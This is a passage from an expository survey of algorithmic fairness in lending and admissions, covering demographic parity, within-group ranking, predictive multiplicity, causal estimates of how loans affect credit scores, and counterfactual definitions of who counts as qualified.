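With no constraint, the lender approves the doctors and engineers, who make up 60% of the men and 30% of the women. It can reach parity either by rejecting all the engineers, which gives up an expected profit of 0.1 on each of 50 loans (5 in total), or by lending to everyone, which loses 0.8 on each of 110 more loans (88 in total). It rejects the engineers, and the selection rate falls to 20% in both groups. If the lender could take sex into account, it would reject 30 of the male engineers at a cost of 3. No woman would lose a loan, and the selection rate would be 30% in both groups.

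Yang and colleagues use the term "masked candidates" for people like the ten women engineers, who belong to the disadvantaged group but have attributes more typical of the advantaged group. Both groups' rates fall when the decisions that can be reversed with the least loss of accuracy are all approvals of people with attributes typical of the advantaged group, as in this example. Both rates rise when those decisions are all rejections of people with attributes typical of the disadvantaged group. In other cases, the result depends on the details of the population.

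The models in *Within-group fairness* do not take group membership as an input, and their behaviour fits this account. Kim and colleagues found that in the Bank and law school data, a parity penalty alone moved both groups' selection rates in the same direction. Adding the directional penalty stopped this. The law school neural network's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 80.9% with the added penalty, while accuracy in the Bank data rose slightly.

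### Legal limits on using group membership

Separate cutoffs for each group avoid the problem of masked candidates, but they are often illegal. By 1971, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Robert Thorndike had argued that employers and colleges could use such cutoffs to select fairly. The US Employment Service later reported some applicants' test results as percentiles within their own racial group. An employer that took everyone above a given percentile would select the same share of each group without changing the ranking within any group.

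The Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed this practice in the United States by forbidding employers to adjust employment-related test scores, or use different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For credit, Yang and colleagues point to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to use an applicant's race or gender explicitly when deciding on a loan. Some jurisdictions also restrict the collection of data on these traits, and applicants may decline to give it.

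The form of matching that Kim and colleagues tested would face the same objection. When they changed only the recorded sex of people in the Adult dataset, the matching model's decision changed for 6.5% of them, compared with 8.5% to 10.1% under the other three methods. A rejected applicant could still argue that their sex had decided the outcome.

If a developer uses group membership during training but leaves it out of the finished model, the model has to rely on attributes that are more common in one group than the other, as the employer in the earlier example relied on hair length. This can change how people rank within their own group, and it makes it possible for both groups to lose places. A law against treating people differently by group therefore pushes lenders and employers away from the method that keeps the ranking and towards methods that may not. Goethals and colleagues accept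 that where an institution cannot use group membership, a method that reorders people may be the best one available, even if its predictions are less accurate.

The limits are looser in medicine. Yang and colleagues say that sex may be a legitimate input to clinical predictions because diseases develop differently in men and women. A hospital could then use different cutoffs for men and women.

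## When the unconstrained score is a sound reference

A rank correlation of 1 with the unconstrained score is good only if that score puts a group's members in the right order. Counts of reversed decisions depend on the same premise. Lazri and colleagues explicitly assume that the most accurate scores are the fairest for comparing members of one group, so they use the unconstrained score as the standard. If that score ranks a group's members wrongly, a good correction has to disagree with it, and a low rank correlation may be a sign of improvement.

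### When separate cutoffs are enough

Goethals and colleagues give an exact condition under which a developer has no reason to reorder anyone. For each person, they define a fair probability, p, which is the chance of the good outcome the person would have without bias. They also define a score, S, which is the best score any model could learn from biased data. They assume that S contains no random error, so any difference between S and p comes from bias.

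Their "affirmative action assumption" is that a decision-maker can reproduce any optimal decision based on p by applying a separate cutoff to S in each group. They prove that this holds exactly when, for any two members x and x′ of the same group,

p(x) < p(x′) implies S(x) < S(x′).

Bias may then lower a whole group's scores, some by more than others, as long as the ranking within the group stays the same. Suppose Ann and Beth are in the same group, and Ann has a higher fair probability than Beth but a lower score. A lender that knew the fair probabilities could set a cutoff between them, approving Ann and rejecting Beth. No cutoff on the scores can do this, because Beth passes any cutoff that Ann passes. If a group contains no such pair, every cutoff on the fair probability p has a matching cutoff on the score S.

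Goethals and colleagues illustrate the condition with a model that predicts high income from years of education. Without bias, a man or woman with x years of education would have a probability of x/50. In the biased data, women's probability is 10% lower at every level of education, so a woman's score is 0.9x/50.

| Years of education | Fair probability | Man's score | Woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
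| 24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.432 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.468 |
| 28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.504 |

In this illustrative example, a single cutoff of 0.5 means that a man needs more than 25 years of education and a woman needs more than 27.8. Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.45 reduces their requirement to 25 years as well. In general, if the fair cutoff is τ, the women's cutoff should be 0.9τ. Men and women have the same distribution of education in this example, so the two cutoffs also produce equal selection rates. The unconstrained score already ranks the women correctly, so a constrained score that reordered them would only add mistakes.

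*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies a similar bias, in which an earlier decision-maker recognised only a share β of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group and recorded the rest as unqualified. The model's estimate for each person in that group is therefore β times the true probability, and because β is the same for everyone in the group, their ranking doesn't change. If β is 0.8, the top two of the ten applicants fall from 0.95 to 0.76 and from 0.85 to 0.68. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 would now reject all ten, but a cutoff of 0.64 for this group would accept the top two.

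### When bias affects only part of a group

Now suppose the ten applicants are women, and the two with repayment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 have taken career breaks. Clerks wrongly recorded 60% of past repayments by women with career breaks as defaults. The unconstrained model therefore scores these two women at 0.4 times their true probabilities, or 0.38 and 0.30. The other eight scores are correct, and the lender has four loans to give.

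| Ranking the lender uses | True repayment probabilities of the four women approved | Expected repayments | Spearman's rho with the unconstrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained score | 0.85, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 3.2 | 0.72 |

A lower cutoff for women would not solve this problem, because the woman at 0.75 is seventh in the unconstrained ranking and the lender would have to make seven loans to reach her. The corrected score ranks all ten women perfectly, yet its rho of 0.72 would look worrying beside most of the values in the matching study. Comparing the lender's choices with the top of the unconstrained ranking would be just as misleading, since it would show two wrong selections and a loss of 0.32 expected repayments when the correction gains 0.7.

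Rho would also be 0.72 if the unconstrained score were right and the constrained score instead marked down women with career breaks. A low rho shows that two scores disagree, but not which is wrong.

Bias can also affect some members of the advantaged group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, imagine a model that screens CVs and unfairly favours men. One man writes about himself as "he" and another writes "I". The first is easier to identify as a man, so the model may rank him higher. A fair correction would raise the second man relative to the first.

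Favier and Calders prove that several common assumptions in fairness research hold only if bias leaves the ranking within each group unchanged. One is that any decision rule that fits a group's data better is also fairer to that group. If developers accept such assumptions, they need only find the best cutoffs, and many of the more elaborate methods are unnecessary. Otherwise, they have to find out which members of a group the bias affects.

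They also argue that when a constrained model reorders people within a group, these assumptions must be false. But a model can also do this because it cannot use group membership or because its training involves chance, even if the bias in the data affects everyone in the group equally.

### The reply of Kim, Yu and Kim

In *Within-group fairness*, Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that the unconstrained model is biased, so people can't claim unfair treatment just because a fairer model ranks them lower. They reply by assuming that historical bias in training data is between groups, not between individuals in the same group. They call this assumption "not too absurd" but say it needs more debate, which they leave for later work.

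The assumption is most plausible when bias depends only on group membership, for example if a loan officer marks down every application with "female" on the form by the same amount. It is less plausible when bias depends on something only some members have, such as a career break, a foreign-sounding name or an address in a particular neighbourhood. Developers can sometimes check for a specific cause, for instance by auditing the records of women with career breaks, but they cannot check the assumption in general because nobody observes the fair probabilities.

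Recorded outcomes are not an independent check either. In the career-break example, the recorded defaults contain the clerks' mistakes, so the unconstrained score would predict those records better than the corrected score would. Goethals and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes in their datasets are right. They acknowledge that this assumption makes demographic parity harder to justify, because it is less clear why anyone should depart from outcomes that are right.

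### Biased records and a biased world

A fair probability is different from a true score, the actual probability of repaying. Suppose the clerks made no mistakes, and employers pay women so badly after career breaks that the two women repay with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.30. Without that discrimination, their probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.75. If the lender ranks the women by these fair probabilities, it makes the same four loans as in the second row of the table, but it can now expect only 2.18 repayments, compared with 2.5 under the unconstrained ranking.

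There may be good reasons to lend to these two women anyway, especially if a loan would help them recover from the discrimination, but doing so would worsen the group's repayment record. The order of true scores is therefore the right standard for judging the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Errors in the records are a reason to depart from the unconstrained order, but real disadvantage is a reason only if the loans themselves improve people's later prospects.

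### Outcomes known only for people selected in the past

Even with accurate records, a lender has outcomes only for the people it approved. Suppose 100 women with career breaks once applied for loans. Only 20 had large savings. A loan officer who saw their bank books approved only those 20, and 90% of them repaid. Half of the other 80 would have repaid, so the true repayment rate for all 100 is 58%. The officer approved all the women without career breaks, and 75% of them repaid.

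A new model has data on career breaks but none on savings. In its data, women with career breaks repay 90% of the time, so it ranks them above the others, when they should be below. The model fits every recorded outcome, so no test on past borrowers would reveal the error. If a constrained model happened to reverse this order, the correction would lower its rank correlation. Conversely, if the officer had approved women with career breaks only when they had family connections to the bank, and those borrowers rarely repaid, the model would underrate other women with career breaks.

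Outcomes can be scarce even on a platform built to collect them. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies a hiring platform used by three large employers in Mexico. Applicants answer 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control, and a model for each firm predicts whether they would stay in the job beyond 90 days. The researchers had outcomes for 8,119 applications, all from people the firms had hired by their usual methods, but none for the 172,242 submitted after the firms adopted the tool.

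Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each model ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85% of the time at its own firm, but did no better than chance at the other two. An unconstrained score can therefore be a good reference for one employer and useless for another with similar jobs. The 85% figure also covers only people hired through the firm's old process, so it is little evidence of how well the model would rank people whom that process would have rejected.

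*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, whose developers trained it on approved applicants and then used it to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper treats this as a sign that the rejections had a sound basis. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. If the model missed the same signs of creditworthiness as the original lender, its scores would match the rejections even where the lender was wrong. Lending to some applicants at random would supply the missing outcomes.

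### Smaller groups

A score can be well calibrated for a whole population and still rank the members of a small group in the wrong order. In an invented example, 60% of people with a score of 0.6 are qualified, and 40% of people with a score of 0.4 are qualified.

| Score | Qualified people in the majority | Qualified people in the minority | Qualified people overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 60 of 100 |
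| 0.4 | 35 of 90 (39%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 40 of 100 |

An employer with a cutoff of 0.5 would choose minority candidates who have a 30% chance of being qualified and reject other minority candidates who have a 50% chance. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, prove that this can happen with any cutoff rule based on a calibrated score. They propose also requiring within-group monotonicity, which means that within each group, a higher score never corresponds to a lower share of qualified people.

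Researchers tested how often ordinary scores violate this condition, using US Census Bureau survey data on about 3.2 million people. They treated employed people as qualified, trained a simple model on 100,000 people, and sorted its scores into 15 levels. They counted a person as at risk if, within that person's group, a higher level had a smaller share of qualified people. More than 30% of non-citizens were at risk, compared with almost nobody born in the United States.

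Finer scores put more people at risk, from less than 5% of the population with ten levels or fewer to more than 12% with 40 levels. This was true whether the groups were defined by citizenship, race, gender or disability. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The researchers used 50,000 people to calibrate the scores, so a group that makes up 7% of the population would have only about 90 members at each of 40 levels. The measured share of qualified people could then easily be off by five percentage points. A lender has the same difficulty, because it must also rank small groups on limited evidence.

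Okati and colleagues fix this by merging neighbouring score levels until the order holds in every group, keeping as many levels as possible. In the table, this would give everybody a score of 0.5. In their experiments, employers needed only slightly longer shortlists to find the same number of qualified people. A developer could also use the merged score as the reference for a rank comparison, which would then not penalise a constrained model for reordering people whom the evidence cannot distinguish.

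### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two unconstrained models can be about equally accurate and still rank the same people differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined it in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which competing model the researchers used. That figure includes anyone on whom even one competing model disagrees, so two models chosen at random would usually conflict on far fewer people.

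A more typical comparison comes from college admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for a selective American university, one on a single year of admissions decisions and the other on that year and the year before. Tested on past applicants, the models had AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878. The researchers then scored 19,545 new applicants and divided each model's scores into ten equal bands. The two models put 73.2% of applicants in different bands. Across all applicants, the models' bands were 1.49 apart on average and had a correlation of 0.75. They differed most for applicants in the middle of the range.

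Neither model had a fairness constraint, but if one had, a developer might have blamed the constraint for the whole difference. In the matching study, rho among women in Adult was 0.762 under the squared-gap penalty, almost the same as the correlation between these two admissions models. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but the similarity shows why a rho of 1 is the wrong baseline.

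Disagreement between scores doesn't always change decisions. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These officers read the whole application and used the score as one input among many. If a lender applied a cutoff automatically, the choice of model would change the decision whenever the two scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

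The size of the disagreement depends on the kind of model and the amount of data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports simulations in which the true risks were known. With 500 training records, drawing a new sample could move a patient's predicted risk across a range of nearly 49 percentage points under a two-layer neural network, almost twice the range under a simpler logistic model. With 5,000 records, the predictions were more stable but still varied. For the most flexible networks, changing only the random start of training moved predictions by an amount comparable to drawing new data.

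*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The rule cannot hold for every model, because some simple models give identical scores each time a developer trains them on the same data, however many errors they make. Measuring the disagreement is safer than inferring it from the error rate.

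### A baseline for the rank correlation

A developer can do this by comparing the unconstrained model with retrained copies of itself. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) gives a practical way to produce such copies, which is to resample the data, vary the training settings or random starts, and keep the models that remain accurate. The comparison then has four steps:

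1. Train the unconstrained model about twenty times, each time on a new random resample of the training data and from a new random start.
2. For each group separately, calculate rho between every pair of these models. The average is the baseline.
3. Train the constrained model in the same way, and calculate the average rho between constrained and unconstrained models.
4. Calculate the average rho between pairs of constrained models.

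Suppose the baseline among women is 0.95. If constrained and unconstrained models agree at 0.94, the constraint reorders women hardly more than retraining does. If they agree at only 0.76, the cause may be a consistent change in who ranks above whom, or it may be that the constrained model is unstable. A standard correction for random error helps to tell these apart:

corrected rho ≈ (constrained with unconstrained) / √(unconstrained pairs × constrained pairs).

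If pairs of constrained models agree at 0.95, the corrected value is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80, so the constraint changes the order consistently. If they agree at 0.61, the corrected value is about 1, and the 0.76 comes from random differences between training runs. The correction is approximate because it assumes the random errors in the two kinds of model are independent.

The fourth step matters because a constraint can make training less stable. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained models from different random starts to predict students' performance. Before they applied any fairness method, the models mostly agreed. Afterwards, the predictions for about half the students were still consistent, but those for 20% were little more consistent than coin tosses. This inconsistency did not show up in the models' overall accuracy and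 fairness. Averaging the scores of several models made the predictions more consistent, so a lender could do the same with its constrained models.

The same baseline works for reversed decisions, as long as every model selects the same number of people. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) gives the same warning about comparing models of similar accuracy.

Published results allow a rough estimate of the baseline for Adult. In the matching study, the matching model and the unconstrained model agreed at 0.968 among women. If two unconstrained models differ randomly only because of independent training runs on the same data, the correction formula implies that they should agree at no less than about 0.968², or 0.94. Instability in the unconstrained model then cannot explain the squared-gap penalty's 0.762, so the penalty either reordered women consistently or made the penalized model's training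 unstable. The baseline might be lower if the training data were resampled.

Retrained models can agree closely on a ranking that is wrong. If clerks recorded repayments by women with career breaks as defaults, every unconstrained model trained on those records will tend to rank these women too low. Twenty such models could agree almost perfectly, and their average would still tend to rank these women too low.

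## Measuring what decisions do to later outcomes

Rank correlations and counts of reversed decisions compare two scores for the same people at one moment. However good the baseline, they contain no information about what a loan then does to the borrower. To find that out, a researcher has to compare two futures for the same person:

effect of a loan = later score with the loan − later score without it.

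A lender that approves an applicant never sees how the applicant's score would have changed after a rejection. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of the decision if they can find two groups of applicants who differ only in the decision they received. But approved and rejected applicants usually differ in other ways too, because the lender had reasons for choosing between them.

An average effect is enough to calculate the delayed impact of a constraint. If demographic parity leads a lender to approve another 10% of a group, and a loan lowers their scores by 26 points on average, the group's average score falls by 2.6 points. But the estimate of the average effect has to come from people like the extra borrowers, who usually have lower scores than those the lender would have approved anyway.

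### Lotteries near the cutoff

The most reliable method is a lottery. The lender takes applicants with scores near its cutoff, approves some of them at random, and tracks outcomes for all of them. The approved and rejected applicants differ only by chance, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the decision.

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2006) persuaded a South African consumer lender to randomly approve some applications it would normally have rejected. The loans made borrowers better off by helping them invest and keep their spending steady, and the lender made a profit on them. The lender had been turning away good customers and could not have learned this from its own records.

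Other trials had less encouraging results. In Manila, the same researchers used a credit-scoring system to randomly assign loans to small-business owners near the cutoff. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010) reports that the results did not support the usual claim that such loans raise profits, business size and household consumption. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) studied a digital lender in Nigeria that approved people at random regardless of their credit score. About three months later, borrowers reported substantially higher well-being, but the researchers could rule out any large short-term increase or decrease in income or spending. A lender therefore cannot assume that the average gain from a loan in one market will carry over to another.

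A lottery also needs many people. Take applicants with a repayment probability of 0.65, like the fourth of the ten, and suppose their scores change as Liu and colleagues assumed, rising 75 points after a repayment and falling 150 after a default. A loan then lowers a borrower's score by 3.75 points on average. But each borrower's score moves by 75 or 150, so the average in a small sample depends mostly on luck. The lender would need about 6,400 such borrowers from one group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if rejected applicants' scores never moved. It would also expect to lose 0.75 on each loan at the running example's gains and losses.

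A lottery among individuals leaves lenders' beliefs about the group unchanged, because a few hundred extra loans hardly affect the group's overall record. The self-fulfilling prophecy depends on those beliefs changing, and researchers would have to vary the policy across whole lenders or regions to measure that step.

### Lenient and strict loan officers

Sometimes a lender runs something like a lottery without meaning to. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, studied 51,355 first-time applicants at a British lender whose average loan was £288, at an annual interest rate above 700%. Among applicants of the same nationality at the same branch, chance decided which loan officer each one saw, and some officers approved more people than others. The effect of a loan is then

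(difference in later scores between the officers' applicants) / (difference in the share who took a loan).

Measuring this effect takes a lot of data because officers differed only moderately in leniency. An officer one standard deviation more lenient than average raised an applicant's chance of taking a loan by 2.2 percentage points. If a loan lowers a score by 4.7%, that officer's applicants would score only 0.1% lower on average.

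Liberman and colleagues estimated that a loan lowered the average applicant's credit score by 4.7% within the quarter and by 10% after a year. A simple comparison of people who did and did not take a loan showed drops of 1% and 4.6%, less than half the estimated effect in each case.

Missed payments do not explain the immediate fall in scores, because borrowers were no worse at repaying their debts in that first quarter. The credit bureau seems to have treated the loan itself as a sign of risk. The draft also found some evidence of more defaults a year later, but the published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), concludes that the loans reduced people's scores and later bank credit without affecting repayment.

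If a constraint led more people in a disadvantaged group to take loans like these, the group's average score could fall even if every borrower repaid. This is close to the original worry about a misleading record.

The method assumes that officers affect applicants' finances only by approving or rejecting them. This is plausible here because officers met each applicant once and the law forbade them to give financial advice. The estimate applies only to applicants whom a lenient officer would approve and a strict one would reject.

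### People just above and just below a cutoff

A lender's fixed cutoff allows another comparison, because applicants just above it are nearly identical to those just below it, but many more of them get loans. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, used this method on 735,192 first-time applicants for British payday loans, which are small, very high-interest loans typically repaid within weeks.

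Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of having a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. Since fewer than half of the people near the cutoff got a loan because they crossed it, the researchers divided the change in later outcomes at the cutoff by 0.45 to estimate the effect of a loan. They estimated that a loan lowered a borrower's credit score by 25.7 points, which implies that average scores dropped by about 11.6 points at the cutoff.

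The researchers needed records from nearly the whole market because some people rejected by one lender borrowed from another within days. A lender with only its own files would have counted these borrowers as people without a loan. The researchers also checked that applicants did not cluster just above the cutoffs, as might have happened if they could manipulate their scores, and that people on either side of the cutoffs had similar finances beforehand.

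The length of the study also mattered. For the first two or three months, the loans slightly reduced missed payments and other signs of distress. But six to twelve months after the loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on another debt.

Liberman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison at their lender's cutoff and found no effect on later credit scores. They argue that people near the cutoff already had such poor credit records that another expensive loan gave the bureau no new information. Gathergood and colleagues reply that Liberman's study covers a lender with about 2.3% of the market and an unusually long loan, and that it lacks data on who had borrowed elsewhere. Gathergood and colleagues have better data on borrowing elsewhere, but they also warn that British bureau scores carry limited information, since the country has no standard score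 and lenders mostly rely on their own.

Both studies measure the effect only near the existing cutoff, and a fairness constraint can move the cutoff a long way. The lender in the running example stops at a repayment probability of 0.8. Under the assumed score changes, a loan to someone at 0.8 adds 30 points on average, so a study at that cutoff would support more lending. But demographic parity can lead the lender to approve the seventh applicant, who has a repayment probability of 0.35 and would lose 71 points on average.

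### How far the estimates support the models

None of these studies tested a fairness constraint, but they do bear on the score changes that the models assume.

| Study | People compared | Estimated effect of a loan on the credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathergood and colleagues | Applicants on either side of payday lenders' cutoffs | −25.7 points |
| Liberman and colleagues | Applicants who saw lenient or strict officers | −4.7% at once, −10% after a year |
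| Liberman and colleagues | Applicants on either side of one lender's cutoff | None detected |

The estimates support the idea that a loan can lower a borrower's score. An ordinary regression on all applicants, by Gathergood and colleagues, also gives some support to the outcome curve's assumption that stronger borrowers gain more. In it, a payday loan was associated with a fall of about 58 points for applicants in the lowest tenth of lenders' scores and a rise of about 16 points for those in the highest tenth. They caution that these figures are probably biased. In the tenth where the cutoffs lie, the regression gives a fall of 7 points and the cutoff comparison gives 26, which indicates the size of the bias.

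The values of 75 and 150 have much less support, because a single average effect cannot determine both. If 65% of borrowers repay, for example, an average fall of 25.7 points is consistent with gaining 75 points for a repayment and losing 213 for a default, or with gaining nothing for a repayment and losing 73 for a default. Estimating the gain and the loss separately would require estimates for borrowers with different chances of repaying.

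The results on the average applicant fit the model badly. About 35% of the loans in that study went at least a month into default. At that default rate, the model predicts a fall of about 4 points, whereas a 10% fall from the average starting score of 539 is about 54 points. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ. But the timing doesn't fit either. In the model, scores change only when people repay or default, and these scores fell before most borrowers had time to do either.

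All three estimates come from very expensive British loans. A mortgage or an ordinary credit card might have the opposite effect, by showing other lenders that somebody trusted the borrower.

### Following a group's record

A lender that has already adopted a constraint can track whether the group's record worsens. It needs several years of outcomes, including some from before the change, and it has to separate the constraint's effect from other causes. In the payday study, applicants' scores fell by a baseline of 31.7 points over three years, apart from any effect of the loans. A lender that only tracked its borrowers could have mistaken that fall for an effect of its loans.

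Comparing the constrained lender with a similar unconstrained one helps isolate the constraint's effect. Suppose the group's average score falls by 12 points among applicants to the constrained lender and by 9 points among applicants to the other. The constraint's estimated effect is a fall of 3 points, provided the two averages would have changed by the same amount without it. Miller's study of government contractors, described earlier, compared workplaces in a similar way.

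The lender should follow everyone who applied, and not just its borrowers, whose repayment rate usually falls when it goes further down its list.

Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on how soon after the decision it measures outcomes. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, tested whether loan examiners at a British high-cost lender held some groups to a higher standard. If so, the last few people approved from those groups should be more profitable than the last few from other groups. They found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants in long-run profits. They found none in the short-run measure that the firm used to judge its examiners, so an audit that relied on that measure would have missed the bias.

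### Simulation as an audit

A simulation lets a lender try a policy without lending any money. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) uses simulations to study lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the software used for these simulations. In the lending case, the software repeats the one-step model for many rounds, and the bank uses the new scores to make its decisions in each round.

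The repetition exposed a problem with equal opportunity, which a bank can satisfy every year and still violate over the whole period. Suppose the bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in the first year and 80% in the second, in both groups. If group a has 100 such applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, the bank approves 66 of 120, or 55%. If group b has 20 in the first year and 100 in the second, it approves 90 of 120, or 75%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it arises whenever groups change in size or quality at different times.

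A simulation needs numbers for how decisions change people, and running it does not test those numbers. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for analysing long-term fairness, uses values from earlier studies for lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. Its developers call the result a "what-if" analysis that is only as valid as the model of the environment. If such a simulation agrees with the studies that supplied its numbers, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

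A single assumption in a simulation can determine its result. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a lending simulator in which people who see many rejections become less likely to apply. It compares lenders that aim for equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants with lenders that aim for equal wealth. Under the first aim, 15% to 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Under the second, nearly everyone got a loan, and the best version closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit. But in this simulator a repaid loan makes the borrower richer and a default leaves their wealth unchanged, so lending too much cannot do the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues warned about.

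Simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions affect the result. Among the ten applicants, seven loans produce 4.55 expected repayments and 2.45 expected defaults. These loans lower the group's average score if a default lowers a score by more than 1.86 times (4.55 / 2.45) what a repayment adds. Liu and colleagues assumed a ratio of 2, just above this threshold. A lender that ran the model for a range of ratios would learn that it needs to measure the actual ratio before it can say whether seven loans do harm.

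Palit and colleagues point out that standard credit datasets cannot supply such measurements, because each covers a single point in time under one lending rule. Creager and colleagues recommend simulation when researchers know how decisions change people, and off-policy estimation when they do not. Off-policy estimation reweights the results of an old policy to predict those of a new one. Suppose the old lender approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant, chosen at random, and the new one would approve 60%. Each past borrower of that kind then counts three times (0.6 / 0.2), and each rejected applicant counts half (0.4 / 0.8). If the old lender approved none of them, the data contain no borrowers to reweight, so the method cannot estimate the effect of approving them. The lender could solve this by approving even a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject.

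### When a decision changes who counts as qualified

Feedback can also distort the fairness statistic. Equal opportunity counts only people who have the good outcome, so if the decision affects who has that outcome, a decision-maker can satisfy the constraint by changing who is counted. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, although it distorts the measurement of fairness and does not necessarily give the group a bad record.

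In the example, a classifier decides whether to release or detain people convicted of a crime. Release is the favourable decision, and not reoffending is the good outcome. There are four types of people: safe people never reoffend, dangerous people always do, preventable people reoffend only if released, and backlash people reoffend only if detained. The table shows how many of each type the classifier detained and released.

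| Type | Minority, detained | Minority, released | Majority, detained | Majority, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| Backlash | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preventable | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

An auditor applying the usual definition of equal opportunity would compare release rates among the people who did not reoffend. Each group has 300 of them: the 200 safe people, the 80 preventable people in detention, and the 20 backlash people who were released. The classifier released 180 of the 300 in each group, or 60%, so it satisfies the definition.

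The classifier still treated the minority worse. It detained 40 backlash people from the minority and 20 from the majority, all of whom reoffended because they were detained. The comparison therefore excluded them, and detaining them did not count against the classifier.

The same method works with the other types. Suppose that, compared with the majority's figures, a classifier detains 30 more safe people and releases 50 more preventable people, who then reoffend. It has released 150 of the 250 people who did not reoffend, which is still 60%.

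Blandin and Kash propose a definition of "qualified" that does not depend on the decision actually made. A person is qualified if some available decision rule would give a good result for both the person and the decision-maker. The constraint is then

P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = a) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = b),

where W is the person's welfare under the rule in use and τ is the least that counts as a good result for them. Γ is 1 if some available rule would give the person at least τ at an acceptable cost to the decision-maker, and 0 otherwise.

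In the prison example, the qualified people are those who would not reoffend if released, which means everyone in the safe and backlash types. There are 260 in the minority and 240 in the majority. The classifier released 180 from each group, or 69% and 75%, so it fails the new test. The classifier with the extra 30 detentions fails by more, since it released only 150 of the 240 in the majority, or 62.5%.

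The new definition changes little for a single loan if the lender already counts as qualified everyone who would repay if approved, but it matters more over several rounds. In another example from the paper, prime applicants repay a first loan with probability 0.7 and a second with probability 0.8, while the probabilities for subprime applicants are 0.6 and 0.7. A lender that lends only to prime applicants can say that subprime applicants were unqualified at the start. But lending to them in the second round would have benefited both sides, so they are qualified under the new definition. Because about two-thirds of the minority are subprime, compared with one-third of the majority, the lender's policy fails under that definition.

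The result depends on which outcomes count as good. Blandin and Kash also propose requiring equal shares of each group to reach the welfare threshold, instead of equal selection rates. On German credit data, they set the threshold so that anyone who did not default had a good outcome, which means a lender that rejected everyone would meet the requirement perfectly.

The new definition is also harder to check, because nobody can observe a person's type. A detained person who reoffends may be either the dangerous type or the backlash type. From the records alone, the number of qualified people in the minority could be as low as 180, if nobody in detention was qualified, or as high as 460, if everyone in detention was. The release rate among qualified people in the minority could therefore be between 39% and 100%, compared with 45% to 100% in the majority.

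However, an auditor could recover the 260 and the 240 from random samples, without knowing each person's type. If a court released a random sample of each group, about 52% of the minority sample and 48% of the majority sample would stay out of trouble. Few courts would agree to release people at random. Where cases are assigned to strict or lenient judges by chance, researchers can use the method from the study of loan officers, though they would learn nothing about people whom even the most lenient judge detains.
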